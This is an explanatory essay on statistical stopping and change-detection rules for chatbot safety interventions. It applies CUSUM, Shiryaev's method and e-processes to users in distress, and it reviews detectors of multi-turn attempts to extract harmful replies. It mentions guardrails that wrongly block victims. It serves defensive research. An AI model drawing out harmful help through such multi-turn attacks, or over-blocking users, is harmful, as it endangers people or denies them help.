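A more general method compares the expected result of acting now with the expected result of waiting. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied decisions in which a person can, at every stage, either stop and act or pay for more information. The technique for solving them is backward induction. It starts at the last possible message, when there is nothing left to wait for, and finds the better choice at each probability of danger. The second-to-last message is then easy, because the result of waiting is known, and the calculation continues back to the present. At each step,

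expected loss = the smallest of (loss from acting now, loss from never acting, loss from waiting)

The loss from waiting includes the loss caused by the delay itself and the expected loss after the next message, averaged over what that message might contain.

QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem*, a lecture from an online economics course, numerically solves an example with two possibilities that start out equally likely. A wrong decision either way brings a loss of 25, and each observation carries a penalty of 1.25. The best rule takes 3.34 observations on average. If the penalty doubles, the average falls to 1.49. Above a penalty of 4.24, which is the largest reduction in expected loss that any single observation could bring, it is best to decide immediately.

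Suppose a chatbot's user has a 12% probability of being in danger, just above the 10% threshold for alerting the chosen contact. A false alert carries a loss of 1, a missed danger carries a loss of 9, and an alert that arrives in time prevents the whole loss of 9. Let h be the chance that harm comes before the next message if the user is in danger. As before, the chance that the next message contains the signal is 40% if the user is in danger and 4% if not.

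| Choice | Loss if danger (12%) | Loss if no danger (88%) | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert now | 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Never alert | 9 | 0 | 1.08 |
| Wait for one message, then alert only on a signal | 5.4 + 3.6h | 0.04 | 0.683 + 0.432h |

If the user is in danger, waiting fails when harm comes before the next message. It also fails in 60% of the remaining cases, because the next message contains no signal. If the user is not in danger, waiting avoids 96% of false alerts. Waiting is better than alerting now as long as h, the chance that a user in danger comes to harm before the next message, is below about 46%.

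So a system can pass its action threshold and still do better to wait, because the next message could change the decision. A signal would raise the probability from 12% to about 58%, and an ordinary message would lower it to about 8%, where an alert would do more harm than good.

After the fourth message of the invented conversation, the probability is 38.5%, and no single message could bring it below 10%. So waiting for just one more message has no value, and any chance of harm in the meantime makes waiting worse than alerting now.

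Looking only one message ahead can be misleading, though. Four consecutive ordinary messages would lower the probability from 38.5% to 8.7%, below the threshold. The system could watch for up to four messages, alert at the first signal, and otherwise take no action. If harm cannot occur during those messages, the average loss is 0.54, compared with 0.62 for alerting now. Waiting loses this advantage once the chance of harm before each message reaches about 1.3%. In an emergency the system should alert now, but for a danger that develops over weeks, a few more messages may be worth waiting for.

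### How much time is left

Backward induction gives the probability at which the system should stop waiting and send the alert. The table uses the same losses and signal rates as before, and its columns show different values of h, the chance that harm comes before each further message if there is danger.

| Messages still to come | h = 1% | h = 10% | h = 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
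| 1 | 15% | 14% | 13% |
| 2 | 22% | 19% | 15% |
| 3 | 30% | 22% | 15% |
| 5 | 48% | 26% | 15% |

The threshold for intervening is lower when harm is more imminent and when fewer messages remain. With a 10% chance of harm before each message, the threshold rises with the number of messages remaining but levels off at about 27%. With a 1% chance, waiting adds so little risk that the threshold is still rising at five messages remaining.

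A chatbot doesn't know how many more messages will come, because the user can leave at any time. The system can still alert a friend after the user leaves, but the top row of the table then applies, since no further evidence will arrive. A system that was waiting at 12% should then send the alert, so it needs a timer as well as a rule for reading messages. But the chatbot can't offer a crisis line to someone who has closed the window, so for interventions inside the chat, h should include the chance of the user leaving.

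Ekström and Wang (2022), in *Stopping problems with an unknown state*, derived an exact threshold for a problem with the same structure. A company interviews a candidate who may be good or bad, and a good candidate is more likely to accept another job before the company decides. Hiring corresponds to intervening, and losing a good candidate corresponds to intervening too late. When only good candidates face a deadline and delay has no other cost, their formula reduces to

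threshold odds = (H / B) × (1 + k / λ)

Here H is the harm of a wrong hire, B is the benefit of a right one, λ is the rate at which good candidates disappear, and k is the rate at which evidence about a good candidate accumulates, measured on a logarithmic scale. The ratio k/λ is the average amount of evidence that would arrive before a good candidate disappears. If the candidate is about to disappear, that amount is close to zero and the formula becomes the ordinary threshold, H/B. Ekström and Wang assume that evidence arrives continuously, so their formula wouldn't reproduce the figures in the table, but its threshold moves in the same direction.

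In their model, the passage of time is also evidence. If good candidates tend to disappear quickly, one who is still available after a month is less likely to be good. Likewise, if harm came to 10% of users in danger before each message and always ended the conversation, the arrival of each new message would by itself have a likelihood ratio of 0.9 for danger. The effect is weaker if other users leave at a similar rate, and it reverses if users in danger tend to stay longer.

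The chance that the deadline arrives next may also rise over time. Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, studied this case for an observer who must choose between two possibilities before an unknown deadline. They proved that the two decision thresholds move toward each other and eventually meet, after which the observer should decide immediately, however weak the evidence. The result requires missing the deadline to be at least half as bad as a wrong answer, because otherwise the observer may prefer to run out of time.

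Whether this applies to a chat depends on the user. Someone who writes that they are about to go to bed is more likely to leave soon, so the system should lower its bar for asking or offering help. But many conversations that have already lasted an hour will probably continue for a while. In those, the chance that the next message is the last may fall over time, and the argument for steadily lowering the bar no longer applies.

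A deadline can also delay detection if developers don't reward detecting sooner. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) examines a test in which any detection before a fixed deadline gets full credit and any later one gets none. The best rule under that reward pushes detections toward the deadline, because earlier ones get no extra credit. In one standard case, it never makes a detection before the deadline. A developer who counts only whether the system flagged a dangerous conversation before it ended would encourage the same delay.

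### Asking instead of waiting

Instead of waiting for the user's next message, a chatbot can ask a direct question, which brings evidence sooner but has its own drawback. *On Cost-Aware Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Random Costs and Action Cancellation* (Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz, 2025) studies the general problem of choosing among actions with uncertain costs to find out which hypothesis is true. The aim is to minimize the expected total cost while limiting the average error.

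Take the user at 12% again, and the earlier question about whether they feel safe. A worrying answer comes from 60% of users in danger and 10% of the others. If the system alerts the contact only after a worrying answer, the average loss is

0.52 + 0.648h + q

where q is the cost of asking, on the same scale as the false alert that costs 1. If the chance of harm before the answer is 10%, the loss comes to 0.585 plus q. Waiting for an ordinary message would lose 0.726, and alerting now would lose 0.88. Asking is therefore the best choice unless the question does more than about a seventh as much harm as a needless alert. A gentle question probably does much less than that, though repeating it every few messages would not.

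The question helps here because it catches 60% of the users in danger instead of 40%, but it isn't better in every situation. If the probability is 1.5%, a worrying answer, with its ratio of 6, would raise it only to 8.4%, which is too low for an alert. A spontaneous signal in an ordinary message, with its ratio of 10, would raise it to 13.2%, which is high enough. The question might still be worth asking because the answer could justify a milder intervention, such as offering a crisis line.

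Asking the question can change the decision about the alert only if the probability is between the two thresholds calculated earlier, 1.8% and 20%. For waiting for an ordinary message, both thresholds are lower with these numbers. At a probability of 17%, the system would send the alert after any single ordinary message, so it would gain nothing by waiting for one. A reassuring answer to the question, however, would lower the probability to 8.3%, and the system would not send the alert.

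### Forecasting when harm will come

All of these calculations need an estimate of h, and most detectors don't provide one. They estimate whether a conversation is dangerous now, but not how soon something bad will happen. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes Recast, a system that tries to forecast when a chatbot will first give an unsafe reply to a user seeking harmful help. Harm to a user in distress is a different event, but the forecasting problem is similar.

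After each exchange, Recast estimates the probability that the first unsafe reply will come one turn later, two turns later, three turns later, or not within three turns. It adds the first three probabilities and warns if the total is high enough. Lin and colleagues developed Recast on 10,000 conversations, half of which led to an unsafe reply. The other half included harmless conversations that language models wrote to resemble the harmful ones in topic and wording, so that Recast couldn't succeed just by detecting sensitive subjects.

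Recast warned before the first unsafe reply in 88.3% of the harmful conversations, by an average of 2.41 turns. It also warned in 12.3% of the harmless ones. A conventional model of the same size caught nearly as many harmful conversations (87.4%) but gave false alarms in 17.9% of the harmless ones.

Accuracy varied with the subject and length of the conversation. False alarm rates ranged from 2.4% for misinformation and hate to 24.6% for privacy violations. Recast caught 79.4% of harmful conversations of up to three turns, with a false alarm rate of 5.3%. For conversations of eight or more turns, it caught 93.2%, but the false alarm rate was 19.3% because every extra turn is another chance for a false alarm.

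Lin and colleagues also changed the total probability needed for a warning:

| Probability needed for a warning | Harmful conversations warned in time | False alarm rate | Average lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 91.8% | 18.6% | 3.32 turns |
| 0.7 | 85.7% | 9.8% | 2.07 turns |

Requiring more evidence before a warning roughly halves the false alarms and shortens the lead time by a little over one turn. However, Recast forecasts only whether an unsafe reply will come within three turns, so an average lead of 3.32 turns means that some warnings came too early for the forecast to be correct. The scoring still counts these warnings as successes, so a long average lead can come partly from warning too soon, which is no advantage if each warning leads to an intrusive intervention.

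One conversation shows why a forecast of timing is more useful than a single risk score. For four turns, the user asked about protection against car theft, and Recast gave a risk of at most 0.11. At the fifth turn the user's purpose became clearer, and the risk jumped to 0.85. Recast gave a 41% chance of an unsafe reply at the seventh turn and a 42% chance of one at the eighth, which left less than 2% for the sixth. The unsafe reply came at the seventh turn. With this forecast, a system could wait for one more exchange, perhaps to ask what the user wanted, although the overall risk was already high.

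The headline results are unlikely to carry over to ordinary use. Half of the conversations in the data were harmful. If only one in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of Recast's warnings would be correct at the same error rates. Recast also did much worse when Lin and colleagues used it to stop new attempts against three chatbots, ending the conversation whenever it issued a warning. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 71.5% to 45.9%, so nearly two thirds of the attempts that would have worked still did. For kinds of attempt that were not in Recast's training data, the success rate fell from 80.8% to 55.3%.

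Forecasting harm to a distressed user would be even harder. Lin and colleagues could read the transcript and mark the turn on which the chatbot first gave an unsafe reply. But harm to a user usually happens outside the chat, and the company may never learn whether or when it happened.

### How well the theory fits a conversation

Wald's test assumes that the hidden fact stays the same throughout, but a user may be safe at the start of a conversation and in danger an hour later, after a phone call or several drinks. If a system kept multiplying, the calm beginning would delay its response. Ten ordinary messages lower the product to about 0.009, and it then takes five signals in a row to pass 900, compared with three at the start of a conversation. CUSUM, a method for detecting changes, avoids this by limiting how far the evidence can fall.

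The test also requires known likelihood ratios, and nobody has measured them for most of what users write. Suppose the sign really appears in 8% of messages from users who are not in danger, instead of 4%. Each appearance of the sign then has a ratio of 5, and the product for the invented conversation is about 408. After five messages, a system using the wrong ratios would have intervened, while a test using the correct ones would still be waiting.

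People in danger also differ from one another. The invented rates describe someone who shows the sign in 40% of messages. Someone in danger who shows it in fewer than about 17% would look safer and safer as the conversation went on, because the ordinary messages would outweigh the signals. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, note that when a hypothesis covers many possible distributions, no test is best for all of them. A developer therefore has to decide which kinds of user the system should reach fastest.

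The Oxford conversation, with five remarks about low mood spread over 21 messages, shows the same difficulty. If each remark had a ratio of 10 and each everyday request had a ratio of 0.625, the final product would be only 54, and the probability of danger would be about 5%. The five remarks alone would give a product of 100,000. A ratio of 0.625 is right only if people with depression ask for help with dinner much less often than other people, which seems unlikely. A better model would give a ratio close to 1 to messages that reveal little either way.

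It also matters whether the messages are independent. With the lower ratio used earlier for repeated signals, the invented conversation reaches only 250 and doesn't cross the boundary. A developer can correct the arithmetic by using ratios that take earlier messages into account, but the test is still no longer guaranteed to need the fewest messages. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) shows that a test with two boundaries is generally not the best one when the observations are dependent.

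Tartakovsky and colleagues describe a 1981 result by the statistician Tze Leung Lai, who proved that Wald's test is nearly as fast as possible even with dependent observations, provided that the average evidence per observation stabilizes quickly enough. But the result applies as the permitted error rates approach zero, when tests become very long, so it gives little reason to expect the same speed in a conversation of ten or twenty messages.

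The lower boundary is the part of Wald's test that fits a chatbot worst. Reaching it in Wald's problem means accepting the batch and saving the cost of further tests, but in a chat it means no longer monitoring a user who is still talking. With the invented rates, 7.8% of users in danger would start with five ordinary messages, and the system would stop monitoring them before they had shown any signal.

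Stopping also gains little, because the chatbot has to read the next message anyway to answer it. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2025) studied a problem like the hiring one and showed that rejecting a candidate early is never an advantage when watching is free. The company can wait until the end to reject the candidate, with the same result, so only the decision to accept needs a boundary.

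A chatbot needs thresholds for intervening but none for ceasing to look for danger. When the probability of danger is low, it can answer normally and still take account of whatever the user writes next. Users may object to a system that keeps assessing them, and longer observation gives more chances for false alarms. These are reasons to limit what the system records and to set the thresholds for intervening carefully, but they don't justify ignoring a clear sign of danger in the sixth message because the first five were about homework.

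## Detecting a change during a conversation, and how long to remember

A system that monitors for danger throughout a conversation still needs a rule for how much weight to give earlier messages. Wald's sequential probability ratio test weights all messages equally, so a harmless beginning delays its response to a user who becomes unsafe later.

With the invented signal rates, a signal adds 2.30 to the evidence for danger, measured in natural logarithms, and an ordinary message subtracts 0.47. Twenty ordinary messages therefore bring the total to −9.4. If the user is then in danger, each further message adds 0.64 on average, so it takes about 15 messages to get back to zero and about 27 to reach the boundary of 900 used earlier, which is 6.8 in logarithms.

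### Page's CUSUM

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a simple remedy for factory inspection, now called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". It adds up the evidence as before but resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative:

new total = max(0, old total + log of the likelihood ratio)

The system raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen boundary. In the table, the user sends twenty ordinary messages and then the same five messages as in the original example.

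| Message | Observation | Plain total | CUSUM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | no signal in any message so far | −9.4 | 0 |
| 21 | signal | −7.1 | 2.3 |
| 22 | signal | −4.8 | 4.6 |
| 23 | no signal | −5.3 | 4.1 |
| 24 | signal | −3.0 | 6.4 |
| 25 | signal | −0.7 | 8.7 |

CUSUM passes 6.8 at message 25, while the plain total is still negative. A system that relied on the plain total would put the probability of danger at 0.05%, half the base rate. The same five messages brought the probability to 86.2% when they came at the start of a conversation.

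CUSUM also improves on the many chatbot filters that judge each message alone. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes the factory version of that approach, Walter Shewhart's control chart, which raises an alarm only when a single measurement falls outside set limits. The chart is slow to detect small changes because it uses only the latest measurement. In the example, it would never raise an alarm, since no single message adds more than 2.3.

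Wald's test limits the share of safe users who ever cause a false alarm, however long they keep writing. CUSUM can't do this, because after each reset a random run of messages can still push the total to the boundary, so a safe user who writes for long enough will eventually set off the alarm. Developers therefore measure its false alarms by the average number of messages between them. With the invented rates and a boundary of 6.8, that average is about 5,900 messages. A user who becomes unsafe while the total is at zero sets off the alarm after 10.7 messages on average.

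At one false alarm per 5,900 messages, roughly one in 300 safe conversations of twenty messages will have a false alarm. If danger arises in one conversation in 1,000, most alarms will still be false. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, warns about similarly confusing rates per token (a word or part of a word) with rates per text when detecting when a language model starts making things up. A text of 120 tokens gives the detector about 120 chances to raise a false alarm, so a 1% false alarm rate per text is about 120 times stricter than 1% per token.

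### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page designed CUSUM to be practical and did not prove it was the best method. The American mathematician Gary Lorden developed the first theory of which method is best. In *Beyond boundaries*, Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) trace much of his early work on detecting changes to collaborations with researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

Lorden judged a method by its average delay when the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the most misleading possible history. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the total at zero, so its worst-case average delay in the example is the 10.7 messages above. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proved that as false alarms become rarer, CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the shortest that any method can achieve. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping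 Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, strengthened this result by proving that, however rare or common false alarms are, no rule with the same average time between them has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM.

Lorden's lower limit on the delay is approximately

delay = ln(messages between false alarms) / average evidence per message

The average evidence in the formula is the amount a user in danger adds with each message, which is 0.64 in the example. The formula gives a delay of 13.6 messages for one false alarm in 5,900. The true delay is shorter, at 10.7 messages, because the formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. The formula is more useful for showing the trade-off between false alarms and delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 3.6 messages to the delay, while doubling the evidence in each message halves the delay.

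When each message carries very little evidence, even the best method can be too slow. Veeravalli and Banerjee illustrate this with a series of random numbers whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th number. A person can't see the change on a graph. An optimal detector takes about another 500 numbers to find it, and few conversations have that many messages.

These proofs, like the one for Wald's test, assume independent observations with known probabilities, which a chat doesn't provide. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) recommends change detection for monitoring deployed language models but points out that users adapt to the replies they receive.

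Itkin's experiment shows roughly how much is lost when a detector has to learn these probabilities from data. The theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best learned detectors averaged 11–13 tokens on the cases they caught, which were fewer than a third of the total. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the scores, which captured less than a quarter of the available information. Adding up the evidence over time helped, but a better score for each token helped more. A chatbot developer with a weak classifier should probably improve the classifier before refining the rule that adds up its scores.

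### Shiryaev's probability of a change

CUSUM produces a total, but the action thresholds for asking a question or alerting a friend are probabilities. The Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev developed a method in the 1960s that tracks the probability that a change has already happened. It assumes that a safe user has the same small chance, ρ, of becoming unsafe before each message. If the current probability of danger is p, the probability before reading the next message is

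p + (1 − p) × ρ

The system then applies Bayes' rule to the message as usual. Under this assumption, the best rule is to stop as soon as the probability of a change passes a fixed level, according to the summary in Karunamuni and Zhang's *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change*. Veeravalli and Banerjee define the best rule as the one with the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm.

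Suppose that every user starts out safe and that ρ is 1 in 20,000, so about one user in 1,000 would be in danger after twenty messages. Ordinary messages can't push the probability of danger below about 0.008%, because the user's state could change at each new message. This floor serves the same purpose as CUSUM's reset. The probability is 0.13% after message 21, then 1.4%, 0.9%, 8.0% and 46.6% after messages 22 to 25. With the earlier illustrative thresholds, the system would ask a question at message 22, offer a crisis line at message 24 and alert the chosen contact at message 25.

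This method's weakness is that nobody knows ρ. If ρ were ten times larger, the same messages would bring the probability to 90%, and if it were ten times smaller, to 8%. Karunamuni and Zhang studied how to proceed when ρ is not fully known, and a chatbot company could estimate it from past conversations that clinicians have labeled. CUSUM doesn't need ρ, so it may suit a single alarm, such as sending a conversation to a human reviewer, while Shiryaev's method fits a set of interventions with different thresholds.

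### SafeDream

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied CUSUM to conversations in which users try to draw harmful content out of a chatbot over several messages. Before each reply, the system computes a risk score between 0 and 1 from the chatbot's internal activity. It converts the score to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations, and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero.

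If the total is high but still below the boundary, SafeDream simulates eight harmful and eight harmless continuations, each three turns long, and compares the resulting totals. A large difference sets off an early alarm. "Lead" is the number of turns between the alarm and the chatbot's first harmful reply.

| Dataset | Conversations | Harmful ones detected | False alarm rate | Average lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
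| XGuard-Train | about 30,700 | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| SafeDialBench | about 4,000 | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.20 turns |
| SafeMTData | about 1,700 | 89.7% | 8.0% | 1.06 turns |

Yan and colleagues tested the system on XGuard-Train without CUSUM, the part that adds up evidence. The lead rose slightly, to 1.49 turns, but false alarms rose from 7.9% to 13.8%. The early warning came mainly from the simulated continuations. Without them, the lead fell to 0.53 turns.

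Yan and colleagues cite Moustakides's proof to support their choice, but the proof doesn't cover SafeDream because its scores are not true likelihood ratios. SafeDream's baseline is also unusual. Itkin sets the baseline halfway between the average scores before and after the change, so a normal observation lowers the total on average. SafeDream subtracts the average score of harmless turns, so those turns don't tend to lower the total. Chance variation can then raise the total, and the false alarm rate may increase in conversations much longer than the five turns typical of XGuard-Train.

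The lead also depends heavily on what counts as a harmful reply. Yan and colleagues measured it to the first reply that at least two of three automated judges labelled harmful. If one judge is enough, the first harmful reply comes earlier, and the same detector's average lead of 1.11 turns becomes a delay of 1.53 turns.

Detection would probably be harder in ordinary use than in these tests. GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations, and the researchers replaced any that a judge flagged, which removed some of the most confusing cases. They also tested only one chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B. Even at the published error rates, only about 1% of the alarms would be correct if one conversation in 1,000 were harmful.

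### Scores that fade

CUSUM forgets reassuring evidence when it resets, but it remembers alarming evidence until ordinary messages cancel it out. Another approach is to let all evidence fade. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *HRGuard*, built a system for conversations in which a user wants help manipulating someone, such as a partner. A language model labels each turn, and the labels carry points: 5 for seeking money through false affection, 3 for isolating someone from friends, and −4 if the chatbot safely refused. The running total is

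new total = max(0, 0.85 × old total + points for this turn)

HRGuard steps in if a single turn scores 5, if the running total reaches 6, or if the model finds certain severe patterns. Old points lose half their weight in a little over four turns. Three consecutive turns that score 3 each bring the total to 3, 5.6 and 7.7, so HRGuard steps in on the third. Without this decay, it would step in on the second.

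Fading also limits how far weak evidence can raise the total. If every turn scores the same number of points, the total levels off at about 6.7 times that number, so if each turn scores less than 0.9, the total never reaches 6, even after hundreds of turns. This protects a user who often says mildly worrying things but is fine. But it could also hide a slow decline, like the one suggested by the five scattered remarks in the Oxford conversation.

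The experiments can't show whether 0.85 is a good choice. Tan and colleagues tried values from 0.70 to 1.00 (no forgetting), and the results hardly changed. The typical harmful turn scored 13–15 points, far above the limit of 5, so HRGuard usually acted within the first two turns, before forgetting could have much effect. All 1,000 conversations were synthetic and only five turns long.

According to the main automated judge, HRGuard's check on the chatbot's replies reduced the share of conversations in which the chatbot gave harmful help from 41% to 7%. Another judge found an increase from 50% to 70%, which Tan and colleagues treat as a sign of how much judges differ. In the main tests, the system was told whether the user was a manipulator or a victim. When it had to treat all users alike, it wrongly blocked 7.6% of victims with one chatbot and 5.2% with another. These victims were asking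 for protection, so blocking them also meant failing to help them.

### Conversational Risk Accumulation

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) uses the term Conversational Risk Accumulation for conversations that become unsafe even though no single message looks unsafe. Its framework measures how far the topic has moved from where it began, how much sensitive information the chatbot has revealed about particular people or organizations, and whether the chatbot is refusing less often. It combines the three measures in a weighted sum.

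The paper's clearest graphs illustrate how this sum should behave, staying low in a harmless conversation and climbing in harmful ones. Mishra and colleagues constructed the numbers by hand, not from actual conversations, so the graphs provide no evidence that the sum behaves this way.

The real tests used eight-turn conversations generated from templates, half of them harmful and half harmless versions on the same topics. The weighted sum scored a harmful conversation higher than a harmless one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a threshold meant to catch 90% of the harmful conversations, it flagged two thirds of the harmless ones.

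A small neural network trained on the same measurements did much better, ranking a harmful conversation higher than a harmless one 92% of the time. When the researchers trained the network on four types of harm and tested it on a fifth, that figure fell to 65% on average, and on some types the network did worse than guessing.

The network ranked attempts written by people above ordinary chats 92–93% of the time, but thresholds set on synthetic conversations worked poorly on other data. With such a threshold, one version of the network caught only 21% of the human-written attempts. In another test, thresholds meant to catch 90% of synthetic harm flagged 80–100% of ordinary chats.

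Mishra and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold from ordinary chats instead. For their preferred version, this raised the threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 and cut false alarms from 100% to zero. They also report that the share of harmful conversations caught rose from 90% to 100%, but raising a threshold can't catch more conversations on the same scores. Even without that inconsistency, a threshold is too fragile to rely on if moving it by 0.016 changes the false alarm rate this much.

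### Memory between conversations

All of these methods start again when the user opens a new chat. OpenAI's safety summaries, introduced in May 2026, carry some evidence from one chat to the next. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier signs of suicide risk, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT uses a note only when it bears on a serious safety concern. OpenAI distinguishes the notes from the general memory that personalizes replies, and it keeps the notes "only for a limited time". It consulted mental health experts about how long ChatGPT should consider them, but it did not publish the period.

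A dated description of what the user wrote is more useful to store than a score. If a score of 6 carries over from last month, nobody can tell whether it came from one explicit plan or several bad nights, and the system has to reduce the weight of both at the same rate. With a description, a later system can reassess the evidence and recognize when the user is referring back to something already counted.

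OpenAI reported how much its updates improved the rate of safe responses in tests designed to be difficult:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after, so the size of the remaining problem is unknown. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, with ChatGPT still failing most of the time, or from 60% to 90%, with it failing one time in ten. The updates also included new training in how to use context, so the gains don't show how much the notes contributed.

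In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters more, because a wrong note can affect every conversation until it expires, whereas a wrong alert happens once. The accuracy average is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that about two thirds of the notes scored 4 and the rest scored 5, or that five in six scored 5 and the rest scored 1. The second case would be worrying, since a note that scored 1 might attribute a threat to someone who was describing a film.

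OpenAI didn't publish a false alarm rate either. It found that replies in everyday chats were of broadly similar quality with and without the notes, and that users had no meaningful preference. This is some evidence that the notes don't disturb ordinary use. But if very few users have a wrong note, worse replies to them would barely change an average over everyday chats. A better test would follow people who were never in danger but received a note, and count how often ChatGPT later refused or redirected a harmless request.

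### When old evidence should lose weight

How long to keep a note depends on how long danger lasts. Shiryaev's model assumes that danger never ends once it begins, which is reasonable for a broken machine but not for a person. A simple extension gives danger a chance, r, of passing in each period:

new probability = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × ρ

Suppose a user's last conversation left a 10% probability of danger, 5% of dangers pass each day, and new ones arise just often enough to keep the base rate at one in 1,000. After 30 days without contact, the probability has fallen to 2.2%. One new signal would then raise it to 18.5%, enough to alert the chosen contact, whereas the same signal from an unknown user would raise it only to 1%. After 90 days without contact, a new signal would bring the probability to only 1.9%. The system would just ask a question at either 1% or 1.9%, so the note would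 no longer change the decision, and the company could delete it.

If only 1% of dangers passed each day, a new signal after 90 days would still raise the probability to 30%. A single expiry date for all notes is therefore hard to justify. A bad week before an exam may be irrelevant a month later, while a past suicide attempt can matter for years. Itkin estimated the equivalent of ρ and r for made-up passages by counting how often neighboring tokens changed from accurate to invented and back. A chatbot company could do the same for danger, but it would need clinicians to follow the same users over weeks or months.

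Keeping evidence only while it could change a decision also intrudes less on privacy. Mishra and colleagues suggest fading old information and keeping only the highest-risk items, though mainly to save computing resources. They didn't test how the fading affects errors.

### Returning a user to normal treatment

Once HRGuard intervenes in a conversation, the intervention stays in place until the end. That may be acceptable for a user planning to defraud someone, but a person wrongly flagged in the second message of a long chat would face it for the rest of the chat.

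The opposite mistake is to relax as soon as the worrying messages stop. After message 25 of the example, the probability of danger is 46.6%. Ten ordinary messages would lower it to 0.8%, assuming that a user in danger keeps showing the sign in 40% of messages. But someone who has just disclosed something painful may prefer to talk about something else for a while. If such a user shows the sign in only 10% of messages, each ordinary message has a ratio of 0.94 instead of 0.625, and after ten of them the probability is still 31%.

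A change of subject is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the answer to a direct question is stronger evidence. The reassuring answer in the earlier example had a ratio of 0.44, which at this slower rate counts as much as about 13 ordinary messages. One such answer shouldn't be treated as conclusive, because users may hide how they feel.

Mishra and colleagues recommend waiting for a sustained period of low risk before lifting an intervention. Engineers call this hysteresis, and a thermostat uses it to avoid switching on and off every minute. A developer could implement it by running CUSUM in reverse, adding up evidence of safety from the moment of the alarm. With a boundary of 6.8, it would take 15 ordinary messages in a row to clear the user at the original ratio of 0.625, but 106 at the weaker ratio. The boundary for relaxing need not be as high as the one for the alarm, and it should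 depend on what the intervention is. An extra day of taking more care with ambiguous requests does little harm, but an extra day of refusing to discuss whole subjects does a safe user much more.

The system can also return to normal behavior before it deletes its note about a user. A user who was in crisis on Monday and asks for a recipe on Thursday should get the recipe without a crisis line number below it. The system can keep the note and use it only if a new message makes it relevant.

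## Setting a threshold with a known error rate

The action thresholds worked out earlier only help if the system's probabilities of danger are roughly right, and nobody has measured the base rate or most of the likelihood ratios used to calculate those probabilities. A developer can instead choose a threshold that limits the rate of false alarms, for example so that at most 1% of harmless conversations ever set off an alarm. Whether an alarm justifies a particular intervention still depends on the harms and benefits.

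### Checking again after every message

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. If its errors were independent, a harmless 50-message conversation would have a 0.99^50, or about 60.5%, chance of containing no false alarms, so 39.5% of such conversations would contain at least one. To reduce that to 1%, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.02% of harmless messages.

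Errors within a conversation are rarely independent. If the classifier keeps flagging the same few people, such as novelists writing about a murder, the rate per conversation could be as low as 1%. If no conversation ever contained two errors, the rate would be 50%. So a developer can't work out the rate per conversation from the rate per message alone.

Scientists make the same mistake when they keep testing their data as it comes in and stop once the result looks significant. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about this back to the 1940s. It also cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

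A correct posterior probability doesn't need adjusting for repeated checks. If it is 10%, one in ten users with that history is in danger, however often the system has checked. But the posterior can be correct only if the base rate used to calculate it is correct.

### A running score with a guaranteed limit

Ramdas and colleagues describe a method that doesn't use the base rate, and explain it as a betting game. The system starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each message before reading it. The bets must be designed so that they don't make money on average if there is no danger. The system stakes all its money every time, so the results multiply. Statisticians call the running total an e-process. A large total means either the system was lucky or there is danger.

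The likelihood ratios in the invented conversation are bets of this kind. A safe user sends a signal 4% of the time, which multiplies the total by 10, and an ordinary message 96% of the time, which multiplies it by 0.625. The average multiplier for a safe user is therefore 0.04 × 10 + 0.96 × 0.625 = 1.

A result known as Ville's inequality, after the French mathematician Jean Ville, limits false alarms. If there is no danger,

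probability that the total ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

To see why, suppose α is 1% and the system stops betting once its total reaches 100. For safe users, no bet makes money on average, so their average total is still at most 1. If more than 1% of them had reached 100, their totals alone would push the average above 1.

The limit on false alarms holds however long the user keeps writing. Wald's sequential probability ratio test has the same limit on its upper boundary, but an e-process doesn't need a lower boundary or independent messages. It also doesn't need a correct description of how users in danger write. If the developer's description is wrong, alarms will come later or not at all, but the limit still holds. Unlike CUSUM's total, an e-process's total never resets, so a long harmless beginning delays the alarm.

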